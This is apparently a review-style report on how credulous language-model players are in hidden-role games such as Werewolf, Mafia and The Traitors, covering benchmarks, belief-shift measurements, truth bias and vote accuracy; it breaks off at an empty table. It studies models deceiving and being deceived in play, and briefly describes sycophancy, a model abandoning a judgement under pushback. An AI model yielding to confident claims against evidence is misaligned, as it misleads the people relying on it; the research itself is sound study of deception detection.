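# Credulity of language-model opponents in hidden-role games

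## What is a hidden-role game, and when is a player in it too trusting?

In a hidden-role game, a few players secretly work against the rest, who have to find them through discussion and votes. The best known is Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff devised in 1986 as a psychology student in Moscow. Werewolf is the same game with werewolves in place of gangsters. In this report, "deceivers" means the players who secretly work against the rest, whether a game calls them werewolves, mafiosi, impostors, traitors or, in Avalon, evil players. Deceivers usually know who their partners are. The honest players start in the majority, but most of them know only their own role.

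Researchers have had language models play these games against one another since at least 2023, largely because the games require lying and catching liars. In February 2026, Google DeepMind added Werewolf to Game Arena, a public benchmarking platform where models compete. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents the game as a test of both seeking the truth as a villager and deceiving others as a wolf. But the villagers are also language models, and if they believe claims too easily, a wolf may win without lying well.

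### The rules of three games

Mafia and Werewolf alternate between night and day. At night, the deceivers confer in secret and kill one player. During the day, the survivors talk and then vote one player out. In the rules Brand (2026) uses for a mathematical analysis in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, the players talk until a majority agrees on a name, and everyone then learns whether that player was mafia. Each round, a detective secretly checks which side one player is on. The mafia wins once the others are no longer a majority, and the others win when no mafia members are left. Werewolf players call the detective a seer, and many versions add a doctor, who can protect one player each night.

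The seer is the villagers' only source of hard information, but anyone can claim to be the seer, including a wolf, and a real seer who speaks up is likely to die the next night. In *Werewolf Arena*, Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024) simulated an eight-player game to see how much the seer's information helps. With random votes and no talk, the villagers won 1.2% of 100,000 games. With a seer who announced every wolf it found and villagers who always believed it, they reportedly won 100%. That figure cannot be exactly right, since in the printed procedure the wolves kill the seer on the first night in about one game in seven, but the announcements clearly help the villagers. Believing every announcement works so well here because no simulated wolf pretends to be the seer.

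In Avalon, a leader proposes a team for a quest, and all the players vote openly to approve or reject it. The members of an approved team then secretly choose to pass or fail the quest, and one fail is usually enough for it to fail. The good side wins if three of the five quests succeed, unless the evil Assassin then correctly identifies Merlin, a good player who knows from the start who is evil. Unlike in Werewolf, nobody dies, and players get public evidence from failed quests, each of which shows that at least one member of the team is a deceiver. *AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) adapted these rules for language models.

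The video game Among Us adds a map. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025, *Among Us*) built a text version for models, in which five crewmates do small jobs around a spaceship while two impostors fake jobs, travel through vents and kill crewmates. When somebody reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, play stops for three rounds of discussion and a vote to eject a suspect. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting both impostors. The impostors win by killing until the crew no longer outnumbers them, or by surviving to the 50-step limit. If a crewmate saw a killing, the others must decide whether to believe the report. An impostor who kills out of sight can sometimes win without persuading anyone.

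### How a language model plays

A program runs the game and stores the secret information. On each player's turn, it sends the model a prompt containing the rules, the player's role, any private knowledge that comes with that role, and a record of what everyone has said and done so far. The model returns either a message to the other players or a vote against one of them. Its only information about earlier turns is what the prompt contains. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) uses nearly the simplest version of this setup in its four-player game, Mini-Mafia, where each survivor makes one public statement in each of two rounds and then casts a blind vote.

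Other designers add extra steps. Long games can exceed what a model can read at once, so Light and colleagues had the model keep a running summary to refer to later. Bailis and colleagues let players bid for the next turn to speak. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had the model write a condensed memory and a private plan before picking one action from a list. Such design choices affect how the models play. The role prompt in AvalonBench tells every player "do not pretend to be other roles throughout the game", even though evil players have to pass for good. The rules in the same prompt advise players to keep their identities secret. Evil players often gave themselves away in discussion anyway, and the confusing prompt may be part of the reason.

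Many experiments use self-play, in which one model fills every seat, so the deceiver and its victims share the same strengths and weaknesses. An even score therefore means only that the model lies about as well as it detects lies, whether it does both well or badly. Bailis and colleagues took self-play win rates of 40–60% as a sign that their game was balanced, but each model played only five games, so that range means two or three wins. In Avalon, by contrast, Light and colleagues found that the evil side won 83.3% of 60 games among copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, mostly by making quests fail and otherwise by killing Merlin.

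### Whose win is it?

These evil players scored 83.3% even though they kept revealing that they were evil, so the score does not show that they were skilled at deception. A deceiver's win rate depends on both its own skill and its opponents' weakness, and the rate alone does not show how much each contributed. This is a problem when researchers use win rates to measure deceptive skill.

Mini-Mafia is small enough to write the joint result down. The night always goes the same way: the mafioso kills a villager and the detective investigates the mafioso. Three players wake up, namely a detective who knows the truth, a mafioso who denies it, and a villager who has to choose between them. Costa and Vicente model the mafia's probability of winning, p, as

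logit(p) = v × (m − d)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. Take a mafioso two points weaker than the detective. Against a villager with v = 1 it wins 12% of its games. Against one with v = 0.2 it wins 40%, and against one with v = 0 it wins half, all without having become any better at lying. Real villagers varied about as much. Grok 3 Mini, a small model from xAI, voted correctly 85.7% of the time, while Anthropic's larger Claude Sonnet 4 managed 50.6%, no better than a coin.

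The parameter v doesn't quite measure good judgement, though, because a higher v makes the mafia win more often when the mafioso is the more convincing speaker. In that case, the villager sides with the more convincing speaker and reaches the wrong conclusion.

Not every weak opponent is too trusting. When Light and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play one ordinary good player against rule-based bots, the good players correctly judged which side 76.0% of players were on (a measure called deduction accuracy), compared with 71.8% when a simple bot played that role. Yet good won only 22.2% of the games with GPT-3.5, compared with 38.2% with the bot. The problem seems to have been turning correct suspicions into sensible moves.

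### Trusting too much, and failing to tell

Credulity means raising one's belief in a claim by more than the speaker's reliability warrants. In a hidden-role game, the warranted amount can be very small. In a game with seven players, two of them wolves, a villager who has heard nothing from the seer gives each of the six others a 1 in 3 chance of being a wolf. One of those six then accuses another. If honest players accuse at random, since they know nothing, and wolves pick at random among the honest, then by Bayes' rule the accused player's chance of being a wolf falls from 33% to 27%, because any given honest player is more likely to be accused than any given wolf. Honest accusers would have to be right about 42% of the time, against 33% by guessing, before an unknown player's accusation justified any rise in suspicion. An accusation from an undisputed seer, however, deserves near-certainty.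 Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, found that many models follow accusations, including those from wolves.

Truth bias is a listener's general tendency to judge statements honest more often than they are. It is measured as the share of statements judged honest minus the share that are honest. A listener who judges 85% of statements honest when 60% are has a truth bias of 25 percentage points.

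Discrimination is the ability to suspect deceivers more than honest players, whatever the overall level of suspicion. Yang and colleagues measure it separately from the response to accusations, by comparing a model's suspicion of true wolves with its suspicion of true villagers. Three imaginary villagers in the seven-player game show why it should be treated separately. Each percentage is the probability a villager assigns to a player being a wolf.

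| Villager | Each of the 2 wolves | Each of the 4 honest players | Judged honest (truth: 4 of 6) | Forced vote hits a wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tess trusts everyone | 5% | 5% | 6 of 6 | 2 times in 6 |
| Sam suspects everyone | 95% | 95% | 0 of 6 | 2 times in 6 |
| Dora suspects the right players | 80% | 10% | 4 of 6 | every time |

Tess and Sam have opposite temperaments, but their votes are equally useless. Neither has any reason to suspect one player more than another, so both guess. Warning Tess about wolves might make her as suspicious as Sam, but it wouldn't help the village. A villager who thought each wolf had a 15% chance of being one, and each honest player a 5% chance, would call all six honest, as Tess does, but would still vote for a wolf every time.

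### What a vote shows

In *Mafia*, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) analyse a version of the game in which every player must vote and the player with the most votes is eliminated. A forced vote hides credulity because it shows only whom the voter suspects most, and trusting everyone more by the same amount doesn't change that. Tess has to name someone, so her vote looks like any other accusation. Believing a particular lie does affect the vote, but a villager who believes a wolf's accusation votes against an innocent player, and so looks suspicious rather than trusting.

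A vote that allows refusal gives more away. Brand also treats a variant of Mafia in which the villagers may decline to eliminate anyone. Tess would decline every day while the killing went on at night; Sam never would. Avalon's team votes work in a similar way, since Tess approves every team and Sam rejects every team. (Under the rules of AvalonBench a fifth proposal goes ahead without a vote, so a whole table of Sams would only delay matters.)

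Judging a villager's votes also requires knowing how often a random vote would hit a wolf. With all seven players alive, a villager who votes at random picks one of the two wolves 2 times in 6, because it knows it is innocent and chooses among the other six. Drawing a name at random from all seven players does slightly worse, 2 in 7, which is the ratio of mafia to residents that Braverman and colleagues use. When five players remain, including both wolves, the villager's chance rate is 2 in 4. In Mini-Mafia it is 1 in 2 from the start. A villager who votes for a wolf 45% of the time is therefore doing better than chance with seven players, but worse than chance when five remain and both wolves are among them.

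How often villagers win a whole game by voting at random depends on the voting rule. The 1.2% in the simulation by Bailis and colleagues comes from a rule that removes a player only by majority vote, and random votes seldom produce a majority. If one player drawn by lot left every day instead, and we ignore the doctor for simplicity, the villagers would win far more often, even though the removals would still be random. Seven players remain on the first morning, and the draw removes a wolf with probability 2/7. The villagers go on to win 7 games in 15 if it does and 2 in 15 if it doesn't, which gives them an overall win rate of 8 in 35, or 23%.

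Guessing is not always a mistake, either. Braverman and colleagues proved that in Mafia without detectives, the citizens' best strategy is choosing whom to eliminate at random, because mafiosi can imitate whatever the citizens do until the mafiosi are in the majority. A villager who does better than chance therefore relies on an investigator's report or a deceiver's mistake.

### Why assistants might be gullible

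Nearly all the models in these experiments are chat assistants. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of it. Assistant training then makes the model helpful and agreeable. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the training favours the kind they prefer.

Training a model on human preferences may encourage sycophancy, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with another party's stated view against the evidence or its own earlier judgement. In a familiar case, a user insists that a correct sum is wrong, and the model apologises and gives an incorrect total. The equivalent in Werewolf would be a villager who has good reason to suspect a wolf but abandons the suspicion when the wolf indignantly denies it without answering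 the evidence.

A bad vote can have causes other than sycophancy. In one game that Costa and Vicente print, the detective names the mafioso at once. The villager, Claude Sonnet 4, remarks on how defensive the accused player seems and leans towards believing the detective, but then votes the detective out. Nobody had spoken in between, and the detective's accusation was true.

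## How far do accusations move a model's beliefs about other players?

A vote shows a player's final position but not which statements, if any, changed its beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had heard several statements before it voted out the truthful detective in Mini-Mafia. To find a statement's effect, an experimenter needs to measure the same player's beliefs just before and just after it.

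### Following the sheriff

In *Helmsman of the Masses?*, Du and Zhang (2024) inferred changes in belief from votes. They wanted to know which models make good leaders, so they used a version of Werewolf with a sheriff, who chooses the order of speaking, speaks last and recommends whom to vote out. The sheriff also has an ordinary role and may be a wolf. Before the sheriff's speech, the program asked every other player for a provisional vote. The measure of influence, Decision Change, is the share of those players who switched to the sheriff's choice after the speech. A second measure, Ratio, divides the average reliability the others attribute to the sheriff by the average they attribute to one another, so a value above 1 means that, on average, they trust the sheriff more than each other.

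Eight models each played the sheriff for 30 games, while GLM-3, a chat model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, played everyone else. Only 3.7% to 15.1% of the other players switched their votes, depending on the sheriff. Some of those switches may be chance, since a model may vote differently when asked twice. The sheriffs that players trusted more did not consistently change more votes. Mistral-7B, a small open model, had the lowest trust Ratio of the eight (0.82) but the highest Decision Change, while GLM-4, the most trusted sheriff (1.17), changed the votes of 11.3% of the other players.

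Eight students then played five games each among GLM-3 players. They rated the sheriff well above the other players (a Ratio of 1.34, against 1.05 when GLM-3 filled every seat) but followed it less often (8.3% of the time, against 12.6%). With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance.

Du and Zhang count every switch as a success for the sheriff, whether the sheriff is a seer reporting a real finding or a wolf lying. Their Decision Change measure therefore doesn't distinguish gullible followers from sensible ones.

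### One accusation at a time

Yang and colleagues measured beliefs instead of votes. Seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) played 200 seven-player games of Werewolf, each with two wolves, a seer, a doctor and three villagers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then read the daytime discussion and marked 1,224 messages in which one player cast doubt on another. It labelled a message a suspicion if the speaker only raised the possibility, and an accusation if the speaker said outright that the other player was on the wolf team. Two researchers relabelled 150 messages and agreed with Claude on 144.

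For each message, the program picked one or two surviving players on the village side and gave the model under test everything each one knew at that point. The model rated both the accuser and the target on a scale from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly wolf). It then saw the message, along with its earlier ratings, and reported how far its belief about each of the two had moved, again from −3 to +3. This reported change is the belief shift. Because the games were already over, every model reacted to the same messages. *WOLF*, another Werewolf benchmark, has listeners judge whether each statement is deceptive, whereas the belief shift is how far the listener reports that a message changed its beliefs about the players.

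The main test covered 29 models ranging in size from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. Eleven ran both with and without written reasoning before the answer, for a total of 40 configurations.

On average, a direct accusation by an honest player raised the models' suspicion of the target by 0.98, or about one step on the scale. A direct accusation by a wolf raised it by 0.74. Voicing only a suspicion had less effect, raising it by 0.49 when the speaker was honest and 0.30 when the speaker was a wolf. The models also became less suspicious of the accuser, by 0.51 after an honest player's accusation and by 0.34 after a wolf's. Accusing somebody could therefore help a wolf in two ways, by making the target look guiltier and the wolf look more innocent.

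The effect depends heavily on what the model already thought of the accuser. Yang and colleagues count an accuser as trusted if the model had rated it −3 or −2, and as distrusted if the rating was +2 or +3. Over suspicions and accusations together, a trusted honest player raised suspicion of the target by 0.94 and a trusted wolf by 0.96. For distrusted accusers the figures were 0.33 and 0.14. Size made little difference to the first pair but a good deal to the second, as the shifts after a wolf's message show:

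| Model size (parameters) | Trusted wolf | Neutral wolf | Distrusted wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion | +0.72 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| 5–9 billion | +1.18 | +0.37 | +0.26 |
| 10–29 billion | +0.97 | +0.62 | +0.15 |
| 30 billion and above | +1.00 | +0.60 | −0.12 |
| Six closed models | +0.81 | +0.05 | −0.62 |

The last row comes from a smaller, preliminary trial of models that are not available for download: Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash from Google. When a wolf directly accused another player, these models' suspicion of the target fell by 0.13 on average, and their suspicion of the wolf rose by 0.50.

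Part of the reason is that the closed models were better at telling wolves from villagers before anyone spoke. Their ratings of true wolves and true villagers differed by 2.01 points on average, compared with 1.31 in the largest open-weight group and 0.80 in the smallest. They also followed a wolf much less when they had no strong view of it. But once they trusted a wolf, they did follow it, and the shift was if anything larger than for a trusted honest player (0.81 against 0.63).

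### What should a rational listener do?

Yang and colleagues regard the readiness to follow trusted accusers as a form of uncritical credulity. That judgment requires a standard for how far the belief should have moved, which they don't set. A simplified game can provide one, but only as an illustration.

Return to the villager who, in a game with seven players and two wolves, hears one of the other six accuse another. Suppose that everyone is equally likely to accuse, and that wolves never accuse each other. The target's chance of being a wolf is then

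P(target is a wolf) = P(accuser is honest) × a

where a is the share of honest players' accusations that hit a wolf. If the observer knows nothing about anyone, the accuser is honest with probability 4/6. An honest player who guesses picks one of five people, two of whom are wolves, so a is 2/5. The product is 4/15, which is the fall from 33% to 27% mentioned earlier.

For the accusation to count against the target at all, 2/3 × a must exceed 1/3, which means that honest players must be right more than half the time. (The threshold of 42% given earlier is lower because it scores honest players on all their accusations, including those against the observer, which the observer knows to be false.)

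Yang and colleagues report the shifts for true and false accusations separately, which lets us estimate how often accusers were right in the actual games. When the observer had no strong view of an honest accuser, the average shift was 0.82 if the accusation was true, 0.51 if it was false and 0.71 overall, which implies that about 65% of these accusations were true. That is well above guessing, partly because some accusers were seers who had checked their targets. The table applies the formula with both values of a.

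| The observer's view of the accuser | Target's chance before | After, if honest players guess | After, if they are right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 33% | 27% | 43% |
| Certainly honest | 40% | 40% | 65% |
| 80% likely to be a wolf | 24% | 8% | 13% |

(The starting figures differ because the two wolves must be somewhere. If the accuser is certainly honest, both are among the other five.)

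By this standard, much of what the models did was reasonable. These accusers were accurate enough that an accusation from an unknown player deserves some belief, and one from a trusted player deserves considerably more. It is impossible to tell whether a shift of 0.98 is too much, because nobody has said how many percentage points one step on the scale represents. It could be ten or thirty.

The closeness of 0.94 and 0.96 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an observer can't see who is a wolf. If it trusts two players equally and they argue equally well, it should respond to them equally, even if one is lying. If the model made a mistake, it did so earlier, when it decided to trust the wolf.

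The models do poorly at checking a trusted player's accusations against the record of the game. When the accuser was a trusted honest player, the models' beliefs about the accused shifted by 0.94 if the accusation was true and 0.96 if it was false. When the accuser was a trusted wolf, false accusations moved the models more than true ones, 0.97 against 0.89. The record may have held nothing to contradict some of the false accusations. But the same models reacted more to true accusations than to false ones when the accuser was a neutral honest player, so trust seems to have replaced whatever checking they could do.

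Going along with others can also help a player. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a questionnaire about whether they would rather persuade people or accommodate them, then had them play Werewolf. The more accommodating models identified roles correctly 44–53% of the time, compared with 35–42% for the more persuasive ones, and they won more games. The models' questionnaire scores were all within nine points of one another, and a questionnaire doesn't show how a model reacts when somebody accuses a player it trusts of being a werewolf. Still, the result is evidence against treating deference as simply a weakness.

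### When the accuser is already under suspicion

Distrusted accusers give a cleaner test because we only need to check the direction of the shift. In the last row of the table, suspicion of the target should fall from 24% to 13%. It would still fall to 20% if honest players were never wrong. Wolves sometimes accuse their partners, and the separate averages for true and false accusations imply that distrusted wolves did so about one time in eight. Allowing for this raises the 13% to about 23%, so perhaps the observer should barely react, but it has no reason to become more suspicious of the target.

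Among models with up to 4 billion parameters, a message from a distrusted honest player raised suspicion of the target by 0.37, and one from a distrusted wolf raised it by 0.30. Larger models were less prone to this fault. In the group above 30 billion, the shift was 0.10 after a distrusted honest player's message, too small to distinguish from zero, and slightly negative after a distrusted wolf's. Both shifts were clearly negative in the closed models.

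Trust in the accuser changed even more oddly. If wolves and honest players accuse equally often, an accusation gives no evidence of which side the accuser is on, so suspicion of the accuser should stay the same. The philosopher Erik Olsson's *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes a more general model, in which a listener revises its belief in a claim and its trust in the source together. In this model, a source gains trust by saying something the listener already thought more likely than not, and loses trust by saying something the listener thought unlikely. A villager with no information gives any particular player a 1 in 3 chance of being a wolf, so an accuser should lose a little of that villager's trust.

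The open-weight models moved in the opposite direction, becoming less suspicious of the accuser by 0.51 on average. That would make sense if honest players accuse more readily than wolves do. It is harder to defend in the smallest models, which became almost a full step (0.97) less suspicious of honest accusers they had just rated as likely wolves. Those accusers were innocent, but the models had no good grounds for the change, and they also became less suspicious of wolves they had distrusted, by 0.56. The largest open-weight models became more suspicious of accusers they distrusted, by 0.39 for honest players and 0.47 for wolves.

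Small models make the same error outside games, where an experimenter can state exactly how reliable a source is. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave models four-option multiple-choice questions, each with a hint from a predictor whose accuracy was stated. A predictor that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its hint should have no effect, and a predictor that is never right should push the model away from the answer it suggests. Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, both also in the Werewolf study, moved substantially towards the suggested answer in both cases. They moved away only when the hint said explicitly that an answer was wrong. They seem able to lower a belief when told an answer is wrong, but not to infer from a predictor's accuracy that they should. In a related test, a hint from "my dog" had almost the same effect as one from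 "my friend".

Better results from larger models may not carry over to other settings. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers and then told them that a named news site gave a different figure. The models changed their answers hardly any more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones, and newer and larger models were no more discerning.

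The difference may come from the Werewolf study's procedure, in which the model rates the accuser and then sees that rating alongside the accusation. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that simple instructions, such as rating the source's reliability before answering, improved models' discernment. In an ordinary game, villagers don't get that reminder just before a wolf speaks, so the larger models may be easier to mislead in play than in the test.

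### Can a model report its own belief?

Showing a model its earlier rating could also distort the shift by anchoring the model to that rating, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured such an effect in Gemma 3 12B, a Google model. They had Gemma choose between two latitudes for a city, then offered it advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its mind 13.1% of the time when the prompt displayed its first answer and 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid it. If ratings in Werewolf behave the same way, the reported shifts understate how easily the models are moved.

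The wording of the question may encourage the model to report a change, because the model states how much its belief has changed after the message instead of rating the players again. Even so, zero was the most common shift in every size group, at 42% of answers in the group above 30 billion parameters.

The alternative is to ask for the two beliefs in separate conversations, so that the model never sees its first answer. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) did this with everyday scenes instead of games. The model read a description and gave the probability that a statement about the scene was true. In a separate call, it did the same with one new sentence added. Even without an earlier answer as an anchor, the probabilities from all 15 configurations in the formal tests, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, moved in the appropriate direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points on average.

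Jhang also varied how the new sentence was introduced. When "Someone said that" replaced "Here is something else you learned", 13 of the 15 moved less, but only by 2 to 9 points. A small discount for hearsay may be right when the speaker has no motive to lie, but a Werewolf player who applied it to an accusation would give too little weight to the fact that a third of the other players are wolves.

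No person has read the 1,224 messages and rated the players, so it is unknown whether people's beliefs would have moved less than the models' did. *Under the Influence* (2026) gives some reason to expect that they would have. It cites research in which a Bayesian model that accounts for an adviser's goals best described how people weigh advice. But people may be good at weighing advice and still play Werewolf badly.

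A model's stated belief may also differ from the information it has available. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical readouts, called probes, on the internal activity of three open-weight models playing strategic games. One game was The Chameleon, in which every player except the chameleon knows a secret word, and the chameleon has to blend in. The probes identified the chameleon more accurately than the models did when asked. A Werewolf player that reports growing suspicion of an innocent target might therefore have better information than its answer suggests, but it may not act on that information. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that acting optimally on the beliefs the probes found would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games.

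An accurate belief doesn't guarantee a matching vote. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the players in nine-player Werewolf an external program that continually estimated everyone's role and could weigh evidence by the credibility of its source. Across 200 paired games, the honest side's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39.0%. Yet the players' actions agreed with the program's estimates only about 21% of the time. Giving the estimates to the wolves alone also helped the honest side more than giving them to the honest side alone.

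## Do model players keep their suspicion and aim it at the right people?

A villager who reacts sensibly to an accusation can still lose the game by forgetting it soon afterwards, or by suspecting everyone so equally that the vote is a guess. The belief-shift experiments stop after a single message, so they can't detect either problem. Several benchmarks follow players through whole games and record their suspicions, their votes, or both. The results conflict, partly because the published numbers are not always consistent.

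### Rising suspicion of the wrong people

*WOLF* uses an eight-player game with four villagers, two wolves, a seer and a doctor. After every public statement, the speaker privately reports whether it was deceptive, and each of the other players rates how suspicious it seemed, from 0 to 1. The program then combines this new rating, s, with the listener's earlier suspicion of the same speaker, D:

new D = 0.7 × s + 0.3 × old D

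The latest statement therefore makes up 70% of the score, the one before it 21%, and the one before that about 6%. Suppose a villager's suspicion of a wolf is 50% when the wolf contradicts itself, and the villager rates that statement 0.9. The score rises to 78%. If the wolf then makes two bland remarks that the villager rates 0.3 each, the score drops to 44% and then to 34%. The villager may still remember the contradiction, but it was asked to rate only the later remarks. A falling score is poor evidence that a player has dropped a suspicion.

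In 100 reported games, the wolves won 70 and the villagers won 10, while 20 ended without a winner. Suspicion of the wolves rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% at the end, while suspicion of the villagers and the doctor stayed between 44% and 46%. Judging by these figures, the players slowly work out who the wolves are but usually still lose.

Other figures from the same games give a different impression:

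| Player under suspicion | Average from all observers | Villagers' suspicion at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 53.3% | 46.0% |
| Seer | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Doctor | 60.8% | 51.7% |
| Villager | 47.9% | not reported |

By the end, villagers suspected the wolves less than they suspected the seer and the doctor, the two players most useful to them. These ratings are hard to reconcile with a final average suspicion of 62% for the wolves, since even the doctor, who suspected them most, rated them at only 58.7%. The rising trend also depends on a few long games. At the reported rate of 1.6 percentage points per round, a ten-point rise takes about six rounds, but the average game had 3.4 nights.

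The seer and the doctor have secrets to protect, and other players may mistake their caution for guilt. Average suspicion of the seer fell from 57.2% before it revealed its findings to 48.5% afterwards, so the players seem to respond to useful information.

It is unclear how much data these results are based on. According to the abstract, the players made 7,320 statements, and wolves were deceptive in 31% of their turns. The body of the paper has only 324 statements. Speakers labelled 69.4% of these deceptive, and wolves gave that label to 56 of their own 74. The paper also gives an average of 32.4 statements per game, so 324 statements would come from ten games. Results of 70%, 10% and 20% would also fit ten games. The authors don't name the model that played.

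The labels are doubtful because the speakers labeled their own statements. Ordinary villagers have no secret role, yet they labeled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive, almost the same share as the wolves. Perhaps a model will label any hedge an omission when it has to choose between "truthful" and several kinds of deception.

When observers flagged a statement as deceptive, the speaker had also labelled it deceptive 71–73% of the time. Flagging statements at random would have achieved about 69%, because speakers labelled so many statements deceptive. In the printed counts, observers flagged 57% of the statements labelled deceptive and 44% of those labelled honest, so they could distinguish the two only a little. They judged 47% of statements honest, while speakers had labelled only 28% honest, a truth bias of 18 percentage points. That bias would disappear if a quarter of the "deceptive"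 labels were wrong.

### Voting worse than chance

Votes avoid the problem of self-reported lies, because the program knows who the deceivers are. Curvo (2025), in *The Traitors*, had ten copies of the same model play a game much like Mafia, with three traitors, seven honest players and no seer. The player with the most votes leaves and reveals its role. Three models each played ten games, with these average results:

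| Model | Honest players' votes that named a traitor | Traitors who survived | Honest players who voted for their group's favourite suspect | Votes that changed from one round to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56% | 33% | 83% | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 33% | 73% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 93% | 58% | 90% |

Under the published rules, the first killing comes before the first vote. An honest player then chooses among eight others, three of whom are traitors, so a random guess is right 37.5% of the time. If the first vote removes an honest player, a random guess is more likely to be right in the second, when three of the six others are traitors. GPT-4o's honest players, at 10%, did far worse than random guessing would have.

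Voting that far below chance means that something does separate traitors from honest players, and that the voters respond to it in the wrong direction rather than simply failing to detect it. An outsider could even have used GPT-4o's votes by looking for traitors among the players the honest side did not name.

The survival figures imply that GPT-4o's traitors won all ten games, losing one member in two of them and nobody in the other eight, because no other set of results fits both the average and the spread. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini gives the honest side four or five wins out of ten.

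Credulity could produce votes like GPT-4o's if traitors accuse honest players and the others believe them. A misleading cue could also produce them, if players take some habit as a sign of guilt and honest players happen to show it more often than traitors do. Both may be at work in a GPT-4o game that Curvo prints. The three traitors privately agree to kill Player 6 and turn suspicion on Player 7. The next day, one of them says that Player 7's constant agreement seems suspicious, and an honest player agrees. Another honest player adds that Player 8, who is a traitor, has been oddly silent, and a third suggests looking at both 7 and 8. The group still votes out Player 7, who is honest.

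So the honest players already suspected a traitor but dropped that suspect for the one a traitor had proposed. But they also had a reason to suspect Player 7 that didn't depend on trusting anybody: Player 7 constantly agreed with others, which might be a way of blending in. If honest chat models are especially agreeable, players who treat agreement as a sign of guilt will keep voting against each other. A single transcript can't show whether trust in the traitor or suspicion of agreement matters more. An experimenter could test this by deleting the traitors' accusations from finished games and asking the same model to vote again. If it still picked traitors less often than chance, credulity could not be the whole explanation.

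The share of votes that changed between rounds is a poor measure of whether players hold on to their suspicions, because a player who helps vote somebody out has to name someone else next time. DeepSeek-V3's 97% therefore does not by itself show that it is extremely fickle. In a vote among nine players, for example, seven might vote out Player 4, and the traitors might kill one of those seven that night. Six of the seven players left would then have to choose a new suspect, so the measure would be at least 86% even if nobody had changed their mind about anyone.

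Curvo's "trust network stability" measure doesn't help, because it is the share of votes that stayed the same. A better measure would count only voters whose previous suspect was still in the game. Even that would provide little evidence about GPT-4o, since the eight games in which it removed no traitor lasted only two votes each.

Curvo suggests that the ability to deceive may grow faster than the ability to detect deception, because the most capable model had the most successful traitors and the least accurate honest players. But in self-play, a model's traitors play against honest players run by the same model, so both results describe the same games.

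### Distrusting honest players

Model players also make mistakes that look like the opposite of credulity. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Werewolf in which the village has a seer, a guard who protects a player each night, and a witch with one dose each of antidote and poison. The players elect a sheriff, whose vote counts as one and a half votes. GPT-4o always played the wolves, while the model playing the village varied.

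In one game, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, played the seer. It repeatedly claimed to be the seer and promised to share its findings, but never reported any. The village voted it out on the first day. A credulous village would have believed the claim, which was true. The village had some reason to doubt it, since a wolf can make empty promises too, but the vote removed its best source of information. Claude Sonnet 4 made a similar mistake in Mini-Mafia when it voted against a truthful detective.

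A GPT-4o seer failed in another way. On the first night it discovered that a player called Lucy was a wolf, but it kept this to itself, reasoning that a public role would make it a target. When the wolves attacked the seer, the witch held back the antidote because it didn't know how important the victim was. The seer's suspicion was correct and, as far as the printed reasoning shows, never wavered, but it was useless because nobody else heard about it.

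Trust worked much better in a game where Llama 3.3 70B played the village. The witch announced its role on the first day and became sheriff. The seer later said it had checked the sheriff and found that it was not a wolf. When the wolves killed the sheriff, the badge passed to the seer, who named another wolf, and the village voted that wolf out. At the end, one villager faced one wolf and won because the badge gave the villager's vote more weight. The villagers were right to believe these claims, but a wolf could have exploited the same trust by making similar ones.

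Zhu and colleagues chose these games as illustrations, so the games don't show how often each kind of mistake happens. Across all full games, the village won about 1% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B, 25% with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama 3.3 70B. The differences could come from judging other players better, sharing information more readily, or using the special roles well.

Model players sometimes become suspicious for reasons unrelated to anyone's role. *Carrot Parsnip* is a small game in which one player, the Parsnip, hides among the Carrots, who win by voting it out. According to *Carrot Parsnip: a social deduction game for LLM evals*, models in early tests strongly tended to suspect whoever was picked to speak last in the first round, because that player hadn't said anything yet. They often eliminated that player without a deceiver having to persuade them.

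### Do they get better as the game goes on?

Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, asked models to name everyone's role after each round of Secret Hitler. In the five-player version, three honest liberals play against two deceivers, a fascist and Hitler. Each round the players elect a government, which enacts a policy without showing the others which options it had. The other four players were programs that follow fixed rules, so any mistakes by the model were not due to another language model's skill at lying.

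The table shows how often each model correctly identified the other players when playing a liberal. The last row shows an imaginary player who calls everyone a liberal.

| Player | All roles | Liberals | Fascist | Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
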